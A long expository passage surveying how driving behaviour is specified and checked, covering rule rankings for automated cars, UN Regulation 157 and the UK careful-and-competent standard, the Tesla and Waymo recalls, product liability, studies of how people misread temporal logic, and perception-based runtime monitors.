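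The planner makes a new plan ten times a second. In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenarios, each plan took a median of 28 milliseconds and a maximum of 104. Average compliance across sixteen safety and regulatory rules was almost the same as in a replay of the human drivers' trajectories, but compliance was 2.3 percentage points lower for the speed limit and 2.1 points lower for staying on the drivable surface. Hajieghrary and colleagues describe the planner as a prototype with no formal guarantee of safety.

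Halder and colleagues object that suitable weights vary greatly between scenarios and are easy to misinterpret. For example, a weight of 100 for each second over the line might be reasonable on an empty street but far too low on a blind bend.

A lawyer might prefer to write an exception. Manas and colleagues describe a system whose basic rule forbids crossing a solid line, with an exception that lets a car cross carefully to pass a stalled vehicle. Anyone can read the exception and argue about it, and a monitor can use it to distinguish justified violations from unjustified ones. This works well for common cases such as a stalled vehicle. But someone has to foresee each conflict, and Halder and colleagues think it is often impossible to list every combination in advance.

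### Who should choose the ranking

Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't choose the most important priorities. They want national or global regulations to set the priorities on safety and liability after public debate. They put human safety first and regard the order of the other groups of rules as open to discussion. Their own software had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

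In one of their simulations, the ranking determines which vehicle the car hits. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and move slowly towards the car, which is travelling at 9.5 metres per second and can't stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. If collisions that are the car's own fault rank as worse, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there, which is on the wrong side of the road, at a higher speed. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits might prefer the second ranking, but the people in the vehicles would probably prefer the slower collision.

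Researchers have some evidence about what the public wants. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, asked people to choose between pairs of ways to drive through each of 92 traffic scenarios. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, compared these choices with the predictions of a rulebook that ranks groups of rules. The rulebook predicted the preferred option 80.9% of the time when it put safety-critical rules first, followed by rules on staying on the road and on the correct side. A typical participant agreed with the overall preference about 84% of the time, so the rulebook did nearly as well as one could reasonably expect.

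Allowing a different ranking for each scenario raised the figure to about 85% or 86%. Some improvement was inevitable, because Chang and colleagues chose each ranking to fit the preferences recorded for that scenario. In one scenario, though, the ranking changed for a clear reason. Several pedestrians walk close to the car, and the original ranking favours swerving to leave more space. Most participants preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. A fixed ranking based only on distance can't account for who caused the problem.

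The study provides no evidence on how long a car should wait behind a van. Chang and colleagues had to leave out progress and passenger comfort because their data were limited. They describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Few people seem likely to accept that as a general rule.

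People who write tests also rank rules. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about traffic rules, sets questions in which two to five rules conflict and counts the highest-ranked one as correct. It ranks pedestrians' lives first, followed by emergency vehicles, officials directing traffic, traffic lights, signs and road markings, with "emergency exceptions" last. Read literally, this order puts an exception for crossing a line in an emergency below the rule against crossing it, so the exception could never apply. A driving system that ranked the rules differently would lose marks, even though the ranking is only the benchmark's own.

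### Recording the reasons

A ranking is easier to challenge if the people who chose it have written down why. Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner records how far each plan departs from each rule, but an investigator can't learn from that record why someone considered the departures acceptable.

*An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to record the reasons during design. The method links each permitted manoeuvre to the needs it serves, the sources behind it (such as an article of the traffic code) and the assumptions it depends on. These links are stored in an ontology, a formal description of things and their relationships that a program can check for contradictions.

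When a car approaches a pedestrian crossing, for example, its passengers may want it to stop only if a collision is imminent, while pedestrians may want it to slow down early out of respect for their right of way. The developers have to choose between these preferences. They also have to decide what to assume about a pedestrian who crosses outside the marked area, since an adult will probably wait for the car to pass but a child may not.

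A company could use the same method to explain a ranking. If it places progress above lane-keeping when a vehicle blocks the road, it could link that choice in the record to passengers' need to reach their destination, a legal opinion on solid lines, and the assumption that the car can see far enough ahead to cross safely. If a car later crosses a line just before a bend and meets an oncoming lorry, an investigator could trace the decision to the assumption about visibility and look for other rankings that rely on it.

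Salem and colleagues demonstrated their method on two scenarios under German law. The method can't determine whether the passengers' or the pedestrians' needs should come first, and it doesn't prevent a company from recording a bad reason. Regulators would also need access to the record before they could question the company's reasons.

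## How regulators state and check driving behaviour

Regulators of automated driving use both what lawyers call rules and what they call standards, and the choice affects what they can check. A rule, such as a 30 mph speed limit, defines a breach in advance, so anyone with a radar gun can tell whether a car broke it. A standard, such as the duty to drive carefully, leaves the decision to whoever judges the driving afterwards, who can consider fog or a child on the pavement.

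### A rule for cars that cut in

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways and similar roads until they ask the driver to take over. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, but an amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

If another vehicle cuts in ahead, the system must avoid hitting it when three conditions hold:

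- The other vehicle is slower and keeps a constant speed.
- Its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front wheel was 30 centimetres over the lane marking.
- At that point, the time to collision (the gap divided by the difference in speed) is more than:

difference in speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the other vehicle at 20. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it closes 10² ÷ 12 = 8.3 metres of the gap before the speeds are equal. A delay of 0.35 seconds before the brakes act uses another 3.5 metres. The car therefore needs a gap of 11.8 metres, or a time to collision of about 1.18 seconds.

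| Difference in speed | Time to collision must exceed | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

At a speed difference of 10 metres per second, a collision breaks the rule if the gap was 12 metres but not if it was 11. Even at 11 metres, the system must try to reduce the danger and may not switch itself off. A tester can stage both cases on a track.

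The formula has no term for the road surface. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 16 metres to avoid the collision, but the rule still requires it to do so in 12 metres. The regulation separately requires the system to adapt its speed to the weather but gives no figure.

The cut-in rule has changed little. The original text, available in the legal database Lexploria, contains the same 0.72-second figure. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises supplements up to 2025, which deal with other matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among those due for amendment in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the roughly 90 amendments adopted that month make clear that existing regulations also apply to vehicles with automated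 driving systems.

### The competent driver as a set of timings

Nobody could write a formula for every danger on a motorway, so the original regulation compares the system with a competent and careful human driver in situations that have no formula. An appendix gives guidance on what such a driver could do.

The guidance describes this driver mostly by reaction times. When a vehicle starts to drift across, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 metres per second squared. If the difference in speed is 10 metres per second, this driver needs a gap of about 21 metres when the drift first becomes noticeable.

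The cut-in rule is slightly stricter. A vehicle 11.8 metres ahead when its wheel is over the line was about 19 metres ahead 0.72 seconds earlier. If timing starts at the same moment for the rule and the model driver, the system therefore has to avoid some collisions that the model driver couldn't.

"Competent and careful" works here as a rule, despite sounding like a standard, because a developer can program the timings and run them. Peter Wagner of the German Aerospace Centre has described the first steps towards adding such a lane keeping system to a traffic simulator.

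The model leaves out much of what makes a driver careful. Someone who sees a car stuck behind a slow lorry may slow down before the car moves out, whereas the model driver reacts only once the car starts to drift. The regulation requires "anticipatory behaviour" but doesn't quantify it.

### Where the numbers stop

The regulation sets a minimum following distance for speeds up to 60 km/h. For a car, it rises from 2 metres at 7.2 km/h to 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, the formula that Maierhofer and colleagues wrote for German law gives about 6 metres, and Mobileye's gives about 44 with the cautious values used earlier. All three rules are exact, but the largest distance is more than seven times the smallest.

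The regulation gives exact minimum distances for speeds up to 60 km/h. Above that, where a short gap is most dangerous, the system must follow the minimum distances in the law of the country it is in. In Germany, the relevant article gives no distance in metres.

Regulation 157 is more precise about lane changes than traffic codes that only forbid a driver to "impede" or "endanger" others. A lane change may not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. The approaching driver is allowed 0.4 seconds to react if the automated car has already been moving sideways in view for a second, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. The gap between the two vehicles must never fall below the distance the automated car covers in one second.

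If the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the system must assume that one is approaching just beyond their range, at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The law sets the values for this environment assumption, whereas the industry standard IEEE 2846 lets developers choose them.

Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h and has to assume that a vehicle is approaching from behind at 160 km/h. With the shorter reaction time, it needs a clear view of about 81 metres behind it before it may change lanes. On a German motorway without a speed limit, a vehicle may be approaching at 200 km/h, faster than the car has to assume.

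Before selling a vehicle, the manufacturer has to show an independent testing body that the vehicle complies with the regulation. The body examines the design documents and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. The track tests are easy to repeat because the regulation specifies the speeds and distances. But the regulation also requires the system to be free of "unreasonable risks" and to cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Testers can't measure whether a vehicle meets these requirements in the same way.

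### Careful and competent drivers in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Before a car may drive itself on British roads, the Secretary of State for Transport must decide whether it can do so safely and legally. The Act tells the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles for this decision instead of giving a formula. The principles should ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make the roads safer overall.

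The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains the draft statement, published on 17 June 2026. The statement has ten principles, none of which contains a number. For example, a self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards, adapt to the weather and behave predictably.

CMS reports that the consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The minister expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

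The minister must have "particular regard" to the principles, so a car that falls short on one doesn't automatically fail. The draft also doesn't rank the principles, so the manufacturer has to decide which comes first when, for example, a car can avoid a hazard only by breaking a traffic law.

The government considered setting a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided against one for several reasons:

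- British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the next few years.
- Collision risk varies between types of road, and some police forces' figures have been unreliable.
- Collisions show how safe a car was only after it has driven on public roads, too late for the decision to authorise it.

These are sound objections to a target for outcomes, but the government could still set numerical limits on driving behaviour, such as a minimum gap after a cut-in. A tester could check these limits before any car is authorised.

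### Judging the car as an examiner would

The department reports that its earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent". People in public workshops often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, but they could easily describe how such a driver behaves.

The draft therefore relies on behaviour that an assessor can observe. Two British agencies have adapted the framework used by driving examiners for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

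This partly answers the earlier objection that the Highway Code has no examiner to interpret it for a machine. An examiner can recognise that a car is unpleasantly close to a cyclist even if it breaks no written rule. But an examiner sees only one set of drives, and two examiners may disagree. The manufacturer also needs to know in advance what will pass, so its engineers will probably turn the examiner's judgement into thresholds of their own.

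Under the draft's tenth principle, any human driving data a company uses should represent unimpaired, undistracted British drivers who follow traffic rules. This offers some help with those thresholds, because it would prevent a company from copying the many German motorway drivers who followed too closely. But someone first has to decide which drivers followed the rules, and if a rule is vague, that decision requires the threshold the company is looking for.

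People also disagree about how high the standard should be. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and something safer than the average driver. The second resembles Mobileye's aim. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that automated vehicles could meet this one.

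The department argues that a careful and competent driver is already better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, as evidence that self-driving cars can do better than the average driver. Waymo found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 than human drivers would have had. An insurance study covering 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

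These results are impressive, but they come from one operator, and the insurance study also used data that Waymo supplied. They compare Waymo mainly with ordinary drivers, so they can't show whether it meets the British standard. They also count crashes and claims, so they omit traffic violations that don't cause a crash.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

The United Nations' first regulation on fully automated driving also sets a standard. A working party approved the draft in January 2026. The draft's central requirement, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the regulation in June 2026, and it is number 185 in documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

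The forum held two votes because countries belong to different treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that members of a 1958 agreement voted unanimously for the rules. Under that agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, adopted the same requirements under a 1998 agreement, which does not let vehicles skip checks in this way.

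The regulation is not yet in force. UN News reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but the working party's secretary told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027. The British government also expects early 2027.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft relies on a "safety case" and sets no single performance figure. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car responds safely when other vehicles cut in, argue that its tests cover nearly all the cut-ins the car will meet, and support this with simulations and track tests. Auditors examine the manufacturer's safety management, and the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles after sale and record safety data.

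This approach suits a car that drives in cities as well as on motorways. Regulation 157 could use a formula for cut-ins because it covers roads without pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic in the same carriageway. A list of formulas for every street would be very long, and a car could satisfy all of them and still be dangerous in a situation that nobody had listed.

Manufacturers now state the exact requirements in their safety cases. Anyone with two cars and a test track can check the cut-in rule in Regulation 157, but to assess a safety case, an outsider needs the company's evidence and has to decide whether the argument is convincing. Two manufacturers could also use different thresholds for the same manoeuvre and both win approval.

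### Tesla's rolling stops

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need federal approval before selling them. NHTSA, the federal safety regulator, can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. Two recalls involving traffic law show different ways a specification can fail.

In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars with a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software, which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. The software could deliberately pass a stop sign without stopping. Tesla's recall report to NHTSA lists the conditions under which it did so:

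1. The driver had the feature switched on.
2. The car was approaching a junction where every road has a stop sign.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The software did what Tesla's engineers intended, so the fault was in the specification. In temporal logic, the law on stop signs is roughly:

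G ( entering junction at a stop sign → O stopped at the line )

O means "at some earlier moment". Tesla had in effect added an alternative:

G ( entering junction at a stop sign → O stopped at the line ∨ all seven conditions hold )

The symbol ∨ means "or". A monitor using Tesla's formula would have reported no violation at an empty junction, and one using the law would have reported a violation every time.

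The seven conditions show some care. Human drivers often roll through empty junctions, and Tesla reported that it knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature. But conditions 4 and 5 depend on what the car detects. If the car misses a cyclist, it may roll through when it should stop. A full stop gives both the car and the cyclist more time to react.

The remedy was an update, sent over the internet, that disabled the feature. The recall was unusually simple. The law was clear and the conditions were written down, so NHTSA didn't have to wait for a crash or estimate how often the cars rolled through. Checking the remedy was also fairly easy, since a tester could drive to a quiet junction that met the conditions and see whether the car stopped.

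### Waymo and stopped school buses

American states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi driving around the front of a stopped school bus as children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, counted at least 19 cases that autumn of Waymo vehicles illegally passing a stopped bus.

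Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 for 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was a software update that it had already installed by 17 November. The school district reported further violations after that date and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo declined. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order a recall, opened its own investigation. By then the district had counted more than 20 cases.

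The law on passing school buses was clear and Waymo accepted it, but its vehicles didn't follow it reliably. Nobody suggested that Waymo had chosen to let them break it. A formula for the rule would be short, but even a correct one would not have prevented the violations if the cars misread the bus's signals or wrongly concluded that they could go.

For the same reason, a repair was harder to prove than a violation. A school district could use a camera to show that a car had passed a stopped bus, without seeing Waymo's software. Tesla removed its fault by removing a feature, but Waymo had to make its cars better at something they already did correctly most of the time. If a car fails at one stopped bus in 1,000, a test with 300 buses has a 74% chance of finding no violation.

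A broad standard would have made even the violations harder to prove, because Waymo could have cited its low injury rate to argue that its cars were, on the whole, safer than careful drivers. That may be true, and a British minister who assesses a fleet's performance once a year would have reason to take it seriously. But the specific rule lets a parent whose child was getting off the bus complain about that one car, regardless of the fleet's overall record.

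### The law's view of a wrong specification

Courts may also have to decide whether the specification was wrong or the product failed to meet a correct one. Lerch's *All Agents Created Equal?* examines this question under European and German product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products.

Software that engineers call correct, because it matches its specification, can still be legally defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Tesla's feature could therefore be both correct and defective. Software can also be incorrect without being legally defective, for example if a bug affects only the colour of a menu.

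Lerch compares a specification to the blueprint for a physical product. If the blueprint is wrong, the product has a design defect, and a court decides whether the risk was reasonable given the cost of avoiding it. If the factory departs from a good blueprint, the product has a manufacturing defect, and the injured person only has to show that the product doesn't match the blueprint. By analogy, software that fails to meet its own specification might face the stricter test for manufacturing defects. One objection is that a bug affects every copy, as a design fault does, but Lerch doesn't think this settles the question. He considers the analogy arguable, says nobody can predict whether it will prevail, and assumes in the rest of his analysis that such errors are design defects.

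The analogy would give companies a reason to write vague specifications, because it is easier to show that a car departed from a written promise to stop for every school bus than from one to "respond appropriately".

### Whether the car must contain the rule

A car can stop at red lights because an engineer wrote "if the light is red, stop", or because it learned to stop from recordings of human drivers. In the second case, people may be unable to find the rule in its software. Regulators could require an explicit rule or judge only what the car does.

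Lerch argues that current law may discourage manufacturers from using explicit rules. Once someone finds a bug in a written rule, fixing it usually costs little compared with the harm it could cause, so a court is likely to hold the manufacturer liable for almost any safety-relevant bug. Because nobody can prove that a learned system is always correct, a court would ask whether the manufacturer had tested it sufficiently, and might excuse some failures. A company could therefore reduce its liability by choosing a learned system, even though it offers weaker guarantees.

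This is a prediction about how courts will reason, not a finding from decided cases. Lerch would allow learned behaviour only where a correct solution is too expensive or can't be computed in practice, and would require testing in proportion to the danger.

The case for requiring explicit rules is strongest when the law demands a guarantee. German law requires an automated vehicle to bring itself to a safe state if it could continue only by breaking traffic rules. A system that learned to do this from examples may fail in situations the examples didn't cover. Lerch therefore considers whether such a requirement might oblige the manufacturer to write this behaviour as an explicit rule.

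No car part is perfectly reliable, and the law accepts that brakes occasionally fail. Lerch still defends demanding perfection from software, because engineers can usually write a correct program for a simple requirement at a reasonable price but can't make a brake that never wears out.

The two recalls give only limited support to this argument. The problem in Tesla's cars was an explicit rule. Waymo's cars might have had a perfect rule about school buses and still have passed them, because any such rule depends on a predicate like "the bus ahead has its stop arm out". The car has to work that out from its sensors, usually with software that learned from examples. Lerch acknowledges a similar limit, that nobody can prove sensor input meets the conditions a program assumes.

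Both recalls judged the car by its behaviour, which makes sense because a pedestrian is equally at risk whichever method the engineers used. Explicit rules are still useful to a regulator as evidence. If Tesla's software had learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs, NHTSA would have had no list of seven conditions to read. It would have needed recordings from many junctions to find out when the cars did it, and Tesla couldn't have removed the behaviour by switching off one feature.

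A regulator could require companies to disclose any deliberate exception to traffic law, without requiring them to program the whole car with rules. This would reveal cases like Tesla's before the cars reached the road. It would do little about school buses, for which regulators would still need records of what the cars did. Disclosure would also work only if readers could understand exactly what each exception allowed.

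## Whether people can write and read a specification correctly

A regulator who reads a company's formula has to work out what it allows, and researchers often assume that people can do this. For *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), named after signal temporal logic, Siu, Leahy and Mann looked for evidence and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic. Three of the papers cited relevant social science, and none of the 25 tested the claim on anyone except its own authors, so Siu and colleagues ran their own test.

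### A game of capture the flag

Participants saw a small grid with a robot, a flag, a home area and sometimes a few stationary opponents. To win, the robot had to bring the flag home while avoiding the opponents. Participants also saw a set of rules and had to decide whether a robot that obeyed them would always win. They could answer that it would, that it could lose, or that no plan could satisfy the rules.

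Suppose the robot starts at home and has these rules (a made-up example):

G[0, 30] (no opponent nearby) ∧ F[0, 20] (at the flag) ∧ F[0, 30] (at home)

A robot that fetches the flag and carries it home satisfies the rules. But the robot is already at home at step 0, which satisfies the last part, so it can also satisfy the rules by walking to the flag and staying there, even though it then loses.

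The 62 participants were mostly volunteers from the general public, plus some specialists from formal-methods research groups. Thirteen were familiar with formal methods and 49 were not. Each judged 30 cases, with the rules shown as a raw formula, an indented English translation or a decision tree.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%. However, the rules guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so someone who answered "always wins" every time could expect 50%.

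The format made no significant difference to accuracy. Siu and colleagues don't give separate averages for the three formats, but Foy (2023) reports in *The Illusion of Understanding* that Siu put accuracy at around 45% for all of them. Participants preferred the English version but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main problem. People who knew formal methods scored only slightly higher than the rest, and their scores varied widely.

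Most of the errors were the dangerous kind, in which participants missed that the rules allowed a loss. When a loss was possible, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Participants were also almost as confident when wrong as when right. The group familiar with formal methods was very confident whether right or wrong.

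The rules contained between 17 and 49 symbols, far fewer than a real robot would need, so people who struggle with them are unlikely to be able to check a formalised traffic code by reading it. But the participants had only just learned the game, had no software to help them, and lost less than a dollar for a wrong answer. Siu and colleagues draw no direct conclusion about how well people would check real robots.

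A program could also have answered the question, because "winning" has an exact definition in this game. People are needed when nobody has written down exactly what they want, since a program then has nothing to compare the rules with.

### Writing is harder than reading

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied both reading and writing specifications in *Little Tricky Logic*. Their project began when two of them attended a research talk that introduced temporal logic with a mistake, which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They asked students in a university logic course, and researchers who had used temporal logic before, to translate short statements from English into temporal logic and from temporal logic into English. Many of the statements described a panel of coloured lights.

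| Group | Wrong when turning a formula into English | Wrong when turning English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing specifications was to leave out the "always" operator, G. In English, "if there is an obstacle, the car brakes" means that the car brakes every time there is an obstacle. In temporal logic, the same sentence without G applies only to the first moment of the drive, so a car that sets off on a clear road satisfies it even if it then ignores every obstacle.

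Readers often misunderstood "until". The formula for "the car brakes until the gap is safe" requires the gap to become safe at some point, and half of the 2021 students overlooked this kind of requirement.

The students could check the grammar of their formulas but were not supposed to test the meaning, so proper tools might have caught some of their errors. The choice of language also matters. Microsoft's privacy staff did much better with Legalease, which has no "always" or "until" operators to misuse.

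### Training, displays and language models

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to teach people to check rules more carefully. Their 55 participants judged whether a robot following each of ten sets of rules would always win a similar game. One group just gave their answers. A second had to draw three winning paths before answering that the robot would always win, or one losing path before answering that it might not. A third did the same, but with a runtime monitor that rejected any path that broke the rules.

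The groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, and the differences were not statistically significant. There were only two possible answers, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier 45%. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Hurley and colleagues also marked a question wrong if someone in the monitored group gave up and guessed, which may have lowered that group's score. The exercise itself also has a weakness, because a losing path can exist alongside three winning ones.

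Better displays might help more. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a program that generates an example of behaviour that satisfies the formula a user types. Someone who has forgotten an "always" might see an example in which the car never brakes, and realise the mistake. The researchers found the program useful for writing their own driving formulas, even though they already knew logic well. Their experience is encouraging, but it isn't a controlled test.

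Asking people whether they understand a specification is a poor substitute for such a test. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated program specifications written by a language model about as highly as the reference versions. Siu's participants were confident in their wrong answers too.

Language models also make mistakes when they write specifications. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports that different models tend to make the same errors, so a majority vote among them can choose a wrong formula. It proposes expressing each requirement in two specially designed languages and comparing the results.

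*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 models on 26 specifications in TLA+, a language for describing software systems. The most successful of four prompting methods produced specifications that passed an automatic check of the system's behaviour in 8.6% of attempts. The other three scored zero because of technical failures such as missing modules. All the models had openly available weights, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest commercial models can do.

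### Whether there is a specification to write

In these experiments, somebody had already decided what the correct answer was. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the software verification company Galois, argues that for most systems nobody could decide this. The natural specification for a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, is that the translation must behave like the original. Researchers have proved that a compiler meets this specification, though doing so takes a lot of work, but nobody can state an equivalent requirement for a whole web browser.

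Cryptographic libraries are another favourable case. Galois' *verified cryptographic code for everybody* (2023) points out that the code is complicated and highly optimised, but has a clear boundary with the rest of the software and changes very slowly. Even so, Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that the developers of HACL*, a verified library in use since 2017, twice found bugs in the specifications themselves.

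Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF document format for a project of DARPA, the American defence research agency. The finished specification matched neither what PDF readers do nor what Galois thought they should do, although PDF had looked like an easy case because it has a well-maintained public standard. When a file doesn't open, people blame the program, so every PDF reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does so slightly differently. Most files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid.

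The essay gives five features that useful specifications tend to have. Two requirements from advertising and driving have some of them:

| Feature | Limit on the variance of a housing ad | Safe following distance |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mathematics | Yes, half a sum of differences | Yes, a few terms for speed, reaction time and braking |
| Easy to reason about | Partly, since one woman who sees an ad 100 times can balance 100 men | Yes, anyone can work out the gap by hand |
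| Clear boundary with the outside | Partly, since the baseline depends on which ads people saw before | Partly, since the distance depends on the road and on other cars' brakes |
| Broad agreement | Between Meta and the Justice Department, but outside researchers would count people instead of impressions | On the aim, but three rules give about 6, 27 and 44 metres at 60 km/h |
| Stable when the system changes | Yes, it applies to any delivery algorithm | Mostly, though new brakes or tyres change the values |

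Both requirements are mathematically simple, but there is no broad agreement on them. This supports the essay's view that deciding what a system should do is harder than proving that it does it. Galois expects AI to make proofs easy to produce, but says that even Claude can't tell people what to want.

The argument is strongest against complete specifications. Galois accepts that most systems follow some formal specification in their core functions, and that partial specifications such as test cases are useful. Traffic rules and limits on ad delivery are partial specifications too. Regulators can also settle a disagreement that the market has not resolved. Nobody can force every PDF reader to reject faulty files, but UN Regulation No. 157 sets one cut-in rule for every manufacturer seeking approval under it. The rule defines what counts as a violation, even if people still disagree about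 whether it is strict enough.

### What counts as a pedestrian

Even when everyone agrees on a rule, a computer has to check whether it applies. "Always stop for a pedestrian on the crossing" is short, but the car's camera supplies only pixels, and nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. A formula based on two moving legs would miss someone in a long coat or a wheelchair. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry makes the same point about stop signs and concludes that a formal mathematical specification of the recognition task is impossible.

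A monitor has the same problem if it relies on the car's own detector. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* uses a logic for statements about the boxes that a detector draws around people in a video. The paper shows boxes disappearing between frames, for example because something blocks the view. A monitor could require that a pedestrian detected in one frame is also detected in the next, but this wouldn't help if the detector missed her in every frame.

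Berry would specify such a component by how often it must be right, using human performance as a guide. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images contain stop signs, and the software selects 400 images, 190 of which contain one. Its recall, the share of images with stop signs that it finds, is 95%. Its precision, the share of its selections that are correct, is 47.5%. These figures may be good enough for collecting training images, because people can remove the mistakes. A car with the same software would keep stopping for signs that aren't there, and other cars might run into it. The acceptable figures therefore depend on how people use the software.

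Another reply is to avoid pixels by specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle, as Seshia does with his minimum distance. A tester who puts a dummy on a track, or a pedestrian in a simulator, knows exactly where it is and can measure whether the car stops. On an ordinary street, a monitor inside the car usually has no independent measurement of where pedestrians are, so specifying the whole vehicle works better for testing a car than for producing warnings while it drives.

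### Defining predicates with pictures

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define predicates by example. Their method works as follows:

1. An engineer chooses one or more reference images of a situation, such as a robot's gripper holding nothing.
2. A trained neural network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers. Similar scenes tend to get similar lists.
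3. The monitor converts each new camera image in the same way and measures its distance from the nearest reference.
4. If the distance is below a threshold, the predicate is true.

Engineers can then combine these predicates with "always", "eventually" and "until" as usual. In one example, the rule is that the gripper must always be empty, and the threshold is 0.409. Four successive images have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. In the last image, the gripper has closed on an object, and the distance exceeds the threshold by about 0.02. The robustness value is therefore about −0.02, and the monitor reports a violation.

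The threshold comes from recordings that people or a simulator have labelled with the correct answers. One option is the value that best balances missed cases against false alarms. The safer option finds the image in each recording that shows the situation but is furthest from the reference, and measures that distance. With 40 recordings and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 37th smallest of these 40 distances. The monitor then has at least a 90% chance of catching every image of the situation in a new recording of the same kind.

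For a simple simulated car that had to reach a target, this safer threshold raised recall from 83% to 93% and lowered precision from 87% to 79%. In three simulated tasks with robot arms, the method had an average F1 score of 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for the two rival methods. F1 combines precision and recall. On one of the tasks, sorting blocks, no method reached 0.6.

The method also scored 0.81 on recordings of real robots doing five tasks, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model that judged the same images. The method identified the order of the steps correctly in four of the five tasks.

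A further test on real recordings gave a much worse result. When the monitor had to recognise that a gripper had released an object, its recall was 100% but its precision was only 16%, because an open gripper looks much the same before it picks something up as after it lets go. It agreed with the correct labels in only 16% of the images, about the same as a monitor that reported a release in every image. Kapoor and colleagues note that it still got the order of holding and releasing right in every recording, but this is weak evidence that it recognised releases, since a predicate that is almost always true will also be true after the robot has held something.

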